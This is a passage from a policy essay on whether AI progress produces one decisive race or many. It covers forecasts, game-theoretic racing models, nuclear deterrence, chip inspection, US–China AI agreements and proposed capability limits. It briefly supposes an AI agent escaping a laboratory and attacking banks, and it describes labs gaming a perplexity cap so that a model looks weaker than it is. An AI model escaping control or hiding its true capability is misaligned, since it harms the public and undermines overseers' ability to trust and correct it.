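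The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count it as having arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

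These forecasts depend heavily on METR's report, which the group converts into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. Simple extrapolations of several trends now point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, so the forecast does not depend entirely on compounding. But if nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, the forecast loses much of its support.

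The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to about 75 per cent. The group's model from the summer of 2026, by contrast, seems to have been too slow. A forecast that moves this much in three months justifies preparing for an early arrival, but not planning on a particular year.

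### Would rivals catch up in time?

A lead can stay the same length in months while becoming much more important. Suppose the leader makes a large gain in 6 months, and each gain cuts the time needed for the next by a third, to 4 months, then 2.7 and so on. A rival follows the same path 6 months behind. When the leader completes its first gain, the rival has none. By month 17 the leader has made seven gains and the rival two, so the same 6-month lag now leaves the rival five gains behind instead of one.

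Nothing could follow this path for long, because it implies infinitely many gains by month 18. If each gain instead took 50% longer than the last, the leader would complete its third gain after 28.5 months, when the rival would be more than halfway through its own third. China's lag of three to nine months could therefore be decisive or matter little, depending on whether progress accelerates.

The rival may also be able to catch up faster by stealing or copying the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very rapid progress, think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps even the weights. The leader could make copying harder by using its best models only internally.

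Stolen weights would not make the two sides equal, because the thief would still need chips to run them. Cotra's formula gives a rough estimate of the gap. Today, a country with equally good researchers but a seventh of the leader's compute would have about 38 per cent of the leader's research effort, since √(1 × 1/7) ≈ 0.38. If AI did all the research, labour would depend on compute too, and the figure would fall to √(1/7 × 1/7), or about 14 per cent. Automation could thus make a lead in chips more valuable, even if models leaked immediately. This is the best argument against expecting diffusion to prevent a decisive lead, although it assumes that the thief finds no more efficient way of doing research.

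Leads have not compounded so far. OpenAI pulled ahead with reasoning models in 2024, but Anthropic later caught up and overtook it. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to speed up research much, so this is evidence only about the period before self-improvement begins. If a lead did start to compound, a company would probably hold it, and its closest rival might be another American company rather than a Chinese one.

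### Could better AI overcome nuclear weapons?

Even a very large lead in AI might not let one nuclear power dominate another. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A first strike would have to destroy nearly every enemy weapon at once, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from other networks or find new ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. Fearon therefore thinks even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

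One reply is that the leader might not need to invade. It could outgrow its rival's economy, win over the rival's allies or break into its computer systems without provoking a nuclear response. Nuclear deterrence also does little to protect most countries, since only nine have nuclear weapons and many others have no ally that would use them on their behalf. A leader might dominate most of the world but still be unable to coerce China, Russia or the United States. That would greatly change the balance of power but fall short of a decisive strategic advantage as usually defined.

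Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack first, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike. Fearon's argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone could win a single race outright, but it would prevent a war only if the trailing government believed it too.

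### Racing to the precipice

Belief in a single prize can also make the technology more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

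A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than taking risks, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected benefit is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost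 is therefore ε/*n*. Setting benefit equal to cost gives

*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams each have *s* = 2/2 = 1 and are completely safe. With five teams, *s* = 2/5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Each of the five has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but skimping on safety improves its chances just as much as before.

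The equilibrium changes when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own, strong teams choose more safety and weak ones less. If every team knows all teams' capabilities, only the gap in capability between the top two matters, and the leader's safety is that gap divided by *e*, again capped at 1. The table applies the paper's formulas with *e* = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
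|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. Risk in this model is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Less hostility also lowers the risk, which drops from 60 to 20 per cent for five teams without this knowledge and with µ = 2 if *e* falls from 1 to 0.5.

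Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real laboratories, so the percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not predictions. The model also assumes that there is one prize, that the first team to get it ends the contest, and that nobody can copy a rival's work or catch up later. The single-race view has to prove these assumptions. The model shows what teams might do if they believed they were in such a race, but it gives no reason to think they are in one.

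### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

Later work drops some of these assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, consider two states and let luck affect the result. A new quantity *m*, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably the better performer wins:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

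Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the lead is the difference between the two states' scores. If a state leads by half a point, its chance of winning is 50 per cent when *m* = 0, 62 per cent when *m* = 1 and 95 per cent when *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners improves the odds less. Armstrong and colleagues found that when decisiveness is high, states that can see each other's capabilities may take more risks than states that know only their own. When decisiveness is lower, openness is safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger when they discover they are close. Secrecy about AI progress is therefore not reliably safer, even in theory.

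Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important fission results. As the path to a bomb became clearer, secrecy increased, and the Americans carried out the first test even though some scientists still worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. AI laboratories have also become more secretive, but commercial motives could explain that just as well.

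Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's choices affect the risk of disaster, for example because both states test the technology. This makes the race more dangerous, since each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If states know nothing about their capabilities and enmity is as high as possible, giving the loser as much influence on safety as the winner has can halve each state's precautions.

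But their model still has a single prize, and neither state can copy the other. If the loser could copy the winner's AI a few months later, coming second would be less harmful. In the older model this would be roughly like a lower *e*, and the incentive to cut corners would weaken. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows the state that is behind to catch up. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But diffusion would also give more countries the technology, and each could cause a disaster.

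### How to tell whether a lead is compounding

The two possibilities should look different over the next year or two. No single measure would show which is right, because a new data centre or a badly timed release can shift any of them for a few months.

| What to watch | If a lead is compounding | If it is leaking away |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between American and Chinese models | Grows well beyond nine months | Stays between three and nine months, or shrinks |
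| Gap in ability on an unchanged test | Widens faster each quarter | Stays about the same or narrows |
| Pace at the leading laboratory, allowing for compute | Doubles, then rises again | Rises once and levels off |
| Other laboratories | Show no similar speed-up | Speed up by a similar amount some months later |
| AI agents' share of the human gain in tests like Epoch AI's | Approaches or exceeds 100 per cent | Stays far below 100 per cent |
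| New hacking abilities | Rivals cannot repair the damage before the next advance | Rivals patch the flaws and soon have similar models |

A second acceleration at Anthropic would be especially informative, because the late arrival of reinforcement learning would not easily explain it. A clear acceleration at Google DeepMind would be especially informative too. If several laboratories speed up within months of each other, AI may be improving itself without giving any of them a lasting lead.

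The lag between released models is the easiest sign of a lead to follow, but a company whose AI had begun to improve itself rapidly might stop releasing its best models, so the lag could understate its lead when that lead mattered most. METR's inspectors could see Anthropic's unreleased results but could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded them.

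## What does each answer mean for agreements between states?

A government that fears a rival's lead is growing would want inspectors inside the rival's laboratories, as METR had inside Anthropic. This requires an agreement, and who has to agree depends on how many contestants matter. If there is one race, a deal between the United States and China could cover most of the danger, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. If there are many races, the same deal would leave Russia and Ukraine free to automate their drones, and neither signatory could recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

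The model of competing teams by Armstrong and colleagues roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, that µ = 1 and that enmity is at its maximum. Two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster. A deal that made them act as one team would remove their reason to skimp on safety. Five teams each choose 1/5. A deal between two of them would in effect leave four teams, and the risk would fall only from 80 to 75 per cent. But the model gives all five the same chance of winning, and a deal between two teams far ahead of the rest would reduce the risk much more.

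Diffusion also changes what governments want. Horowitz argued in 2018 that it gives more of them an interest in having rules, but also gives more of them a reason to act alone. Landmines, which are cheap and widespread, show both effects. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, China and Russia stayed out. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they wanted mines for their own borders.

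### What nuclear negotiators could count

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union owned well over 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, so a treaty between them could cover nearly all of them. Most other countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build any. Inspectors could check that promise because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make without large plants.

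The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited things they could see or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a hard case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Because they carried different warheads, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing.

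Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. A file of weights looks much the same whether its owner uses it to sort holiday photographs or to choose targets. A government could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. Researchers are developing methods to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz write that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

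Fujimoto and Benz take three other differences between nuclear weapons and AI from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas companies are building AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The second difference is weaker than it sounds, since training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips. The third is serious because arms talks can take years. The first talks on limiting strategic arms lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, it would fall almost 90-fold during talks of that length.

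Even for nuclear weapons, an agreement between two states is no longer enough. The United States left its missile treaty with Russia in 2019, mainly because it accused Russia of cheating, but President Trump also complained that China had never joined and was free to build the same missiles. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. That November, Trump, Xi and Putin announced new agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

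### Inspecting chips instead of models

States could track chips more easily than models, much as arms treaties track missiles. Few factories can make them, and the data centres that train the best models use so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find them. American export controls already depend on knowing where chips go. Under a treaty, both sides could register their chips, let inspectors count them and open the records of the largest training runs.

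Inspectors would first have to know how many chips each country has. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is enough for 131 clusters of 10,000 H100s, each able to train a strong model in less than a year. China could leave dozens of clusters out of its declaration, and the declaration would still look plausible.

A limit would also have to shrink as methods improved. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a cap of 100,000 chips that was just low enough to block a dangerous model would have to fall to about 2,800 within two years. Long before the cap fell that far, it would stop hospitals and banks from running ordinary software.

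Counting chips also doesn't show inspectors what the chips are doing. To find out, they would need records that companies guard closely, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to show inspectors from Beijing what it redacted from METR's report. Counting chips would work best for the largest training runs, which are concentrated in two countries, and worst for an army running a downloaded model on a few dozen machines.

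### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

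At the White House that September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House has not defined an "incident". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

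Berkowitz writes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is fair. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited strategic weapons, and it was useful even though it didn't limit any weapons itself. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American banks, a quick warning might stop Washington from treating the accident as an act of war.

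Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced the agreement on military decisions. In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule is much stricter, because a drone that picks its own targets would break it but not the second, provided a person had ordered the attack.

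China's public account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Even if they did, compliance would be hard to check, because the same software can wait for an officer's approval or act without it, depending on a setting. The pledge may still influence what each army buys and trains for.

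The Trump-Xi summit produced few results, although both governments say they fear the same disasters. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes forceful joint action very difficult. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

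### Declarations without the two powers

Other governments have tried to agree on rules without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and four civil society groups also signed.

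Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the many-races view, stating that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But they accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

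The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. That leaves out most of the developers whose open-weight models other countries download. Hugging Face's signature may partly make up for this, because the company could refuse to host a dangerous model. People could still get the file elsewhere, but it would be harder.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a much broader agreement. On 23 November he called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had briefed the Security Council on the risks two months earlier. Such a framework would suit a world of many AI races, but its prospects are poor. Guterres's term ends on 31 December,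 and in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

Countries other than the United States and China complain that decisions are being made for them. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. For example, nothing in the incident channel's published terms would require Beijing or Washington to warn Brazil if criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down hospitals there.

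The Paris Call does little to address this complaint, since Bahrain is the only signatory state outside Europe and North America. China has done more to court poorer countries. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Partners may gain cheap models and training, but they do not necessarily gain influence over what either of the two powers builds.

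### Limits that companies might set

AI laboratories, as well as states, could be parties to an agreement. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far their AI systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

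Such a limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is calculated from the pretraining loss that OpenAI had just published. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve, whereas scores on most tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right.

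Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last two objections are related. Companies usually want high scores, but a company close to a legal or voluntary limit would want its model to look weak. It could leave the base model unchanged and add skills through reinforcement learning, making the model more dangerous without changing its official score, because pretraining loss does not capture those skills.

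Like the slowdown Amodei proposed, a limit among American companies alone would last only as long as their lead. After that, Chinese laboratories could exceed the limit and publish their models' weights. A limit that included the leading Chinese companies could last longer and would require perhaps a dozen signatures instead of nearly two hundred.

### Measures that help in both cases

Negotiators do not have to settle how many races there are before they start. The table compares the main proposals on each assumption.

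| Measure | If there is one race | If there are many | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | Makes an accident less likely to look like an attack | Useful if other countries can join | Either side can keep quiet |
| Human approval for nuclear and major military decisions | Covers the most dangerous pair | Leaves out most current wars | Nearly impossible to check |
| Testing for hacking and biological risks before release | Gives both governments warning | Very useful, because nobody can recall published weights | Misses models that companies keep private |
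| Repairing software flaws and protecting hospitals and power grids | Reduces what a leader could do with its lead | Works against any attacker | Slow and expensive |
| Registering and inspecting chips | Covers most of the world's compute | Does little about older or smaller models | Nobody knows the true number of chips in China |
| Limits on the best models | Could include nearly every contestant | Outsiders eventually pass the limit | No agreed way to measure capability |

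The first, third and fourth measures are the safest choices, because each helps no matter who is racing and none requires a government to trust its rival's promise to stop. The first resembles what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Horowitz and colleagues proposed such measures for military AI in 2020, and Fujimoto and Benz think it may still be too early for formal arms control. However, a government that shares its methods of testing for dangerous abilities may also teach its rival how to produce them.

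Limits on chips or models could achieve more, but they depend heavily on the two leading countries. It would be a mistake either to wait for every government to agree while those two moved far ahead, or to let them write rules that nobody else could join. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided both mistakes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in less than two weeks, then opened it to everyone, and more than a hundred countries joined. France and China refused and kept testing bombs in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively, but the three countries that had carried out nearly all the earlier tests moved theirs underground.
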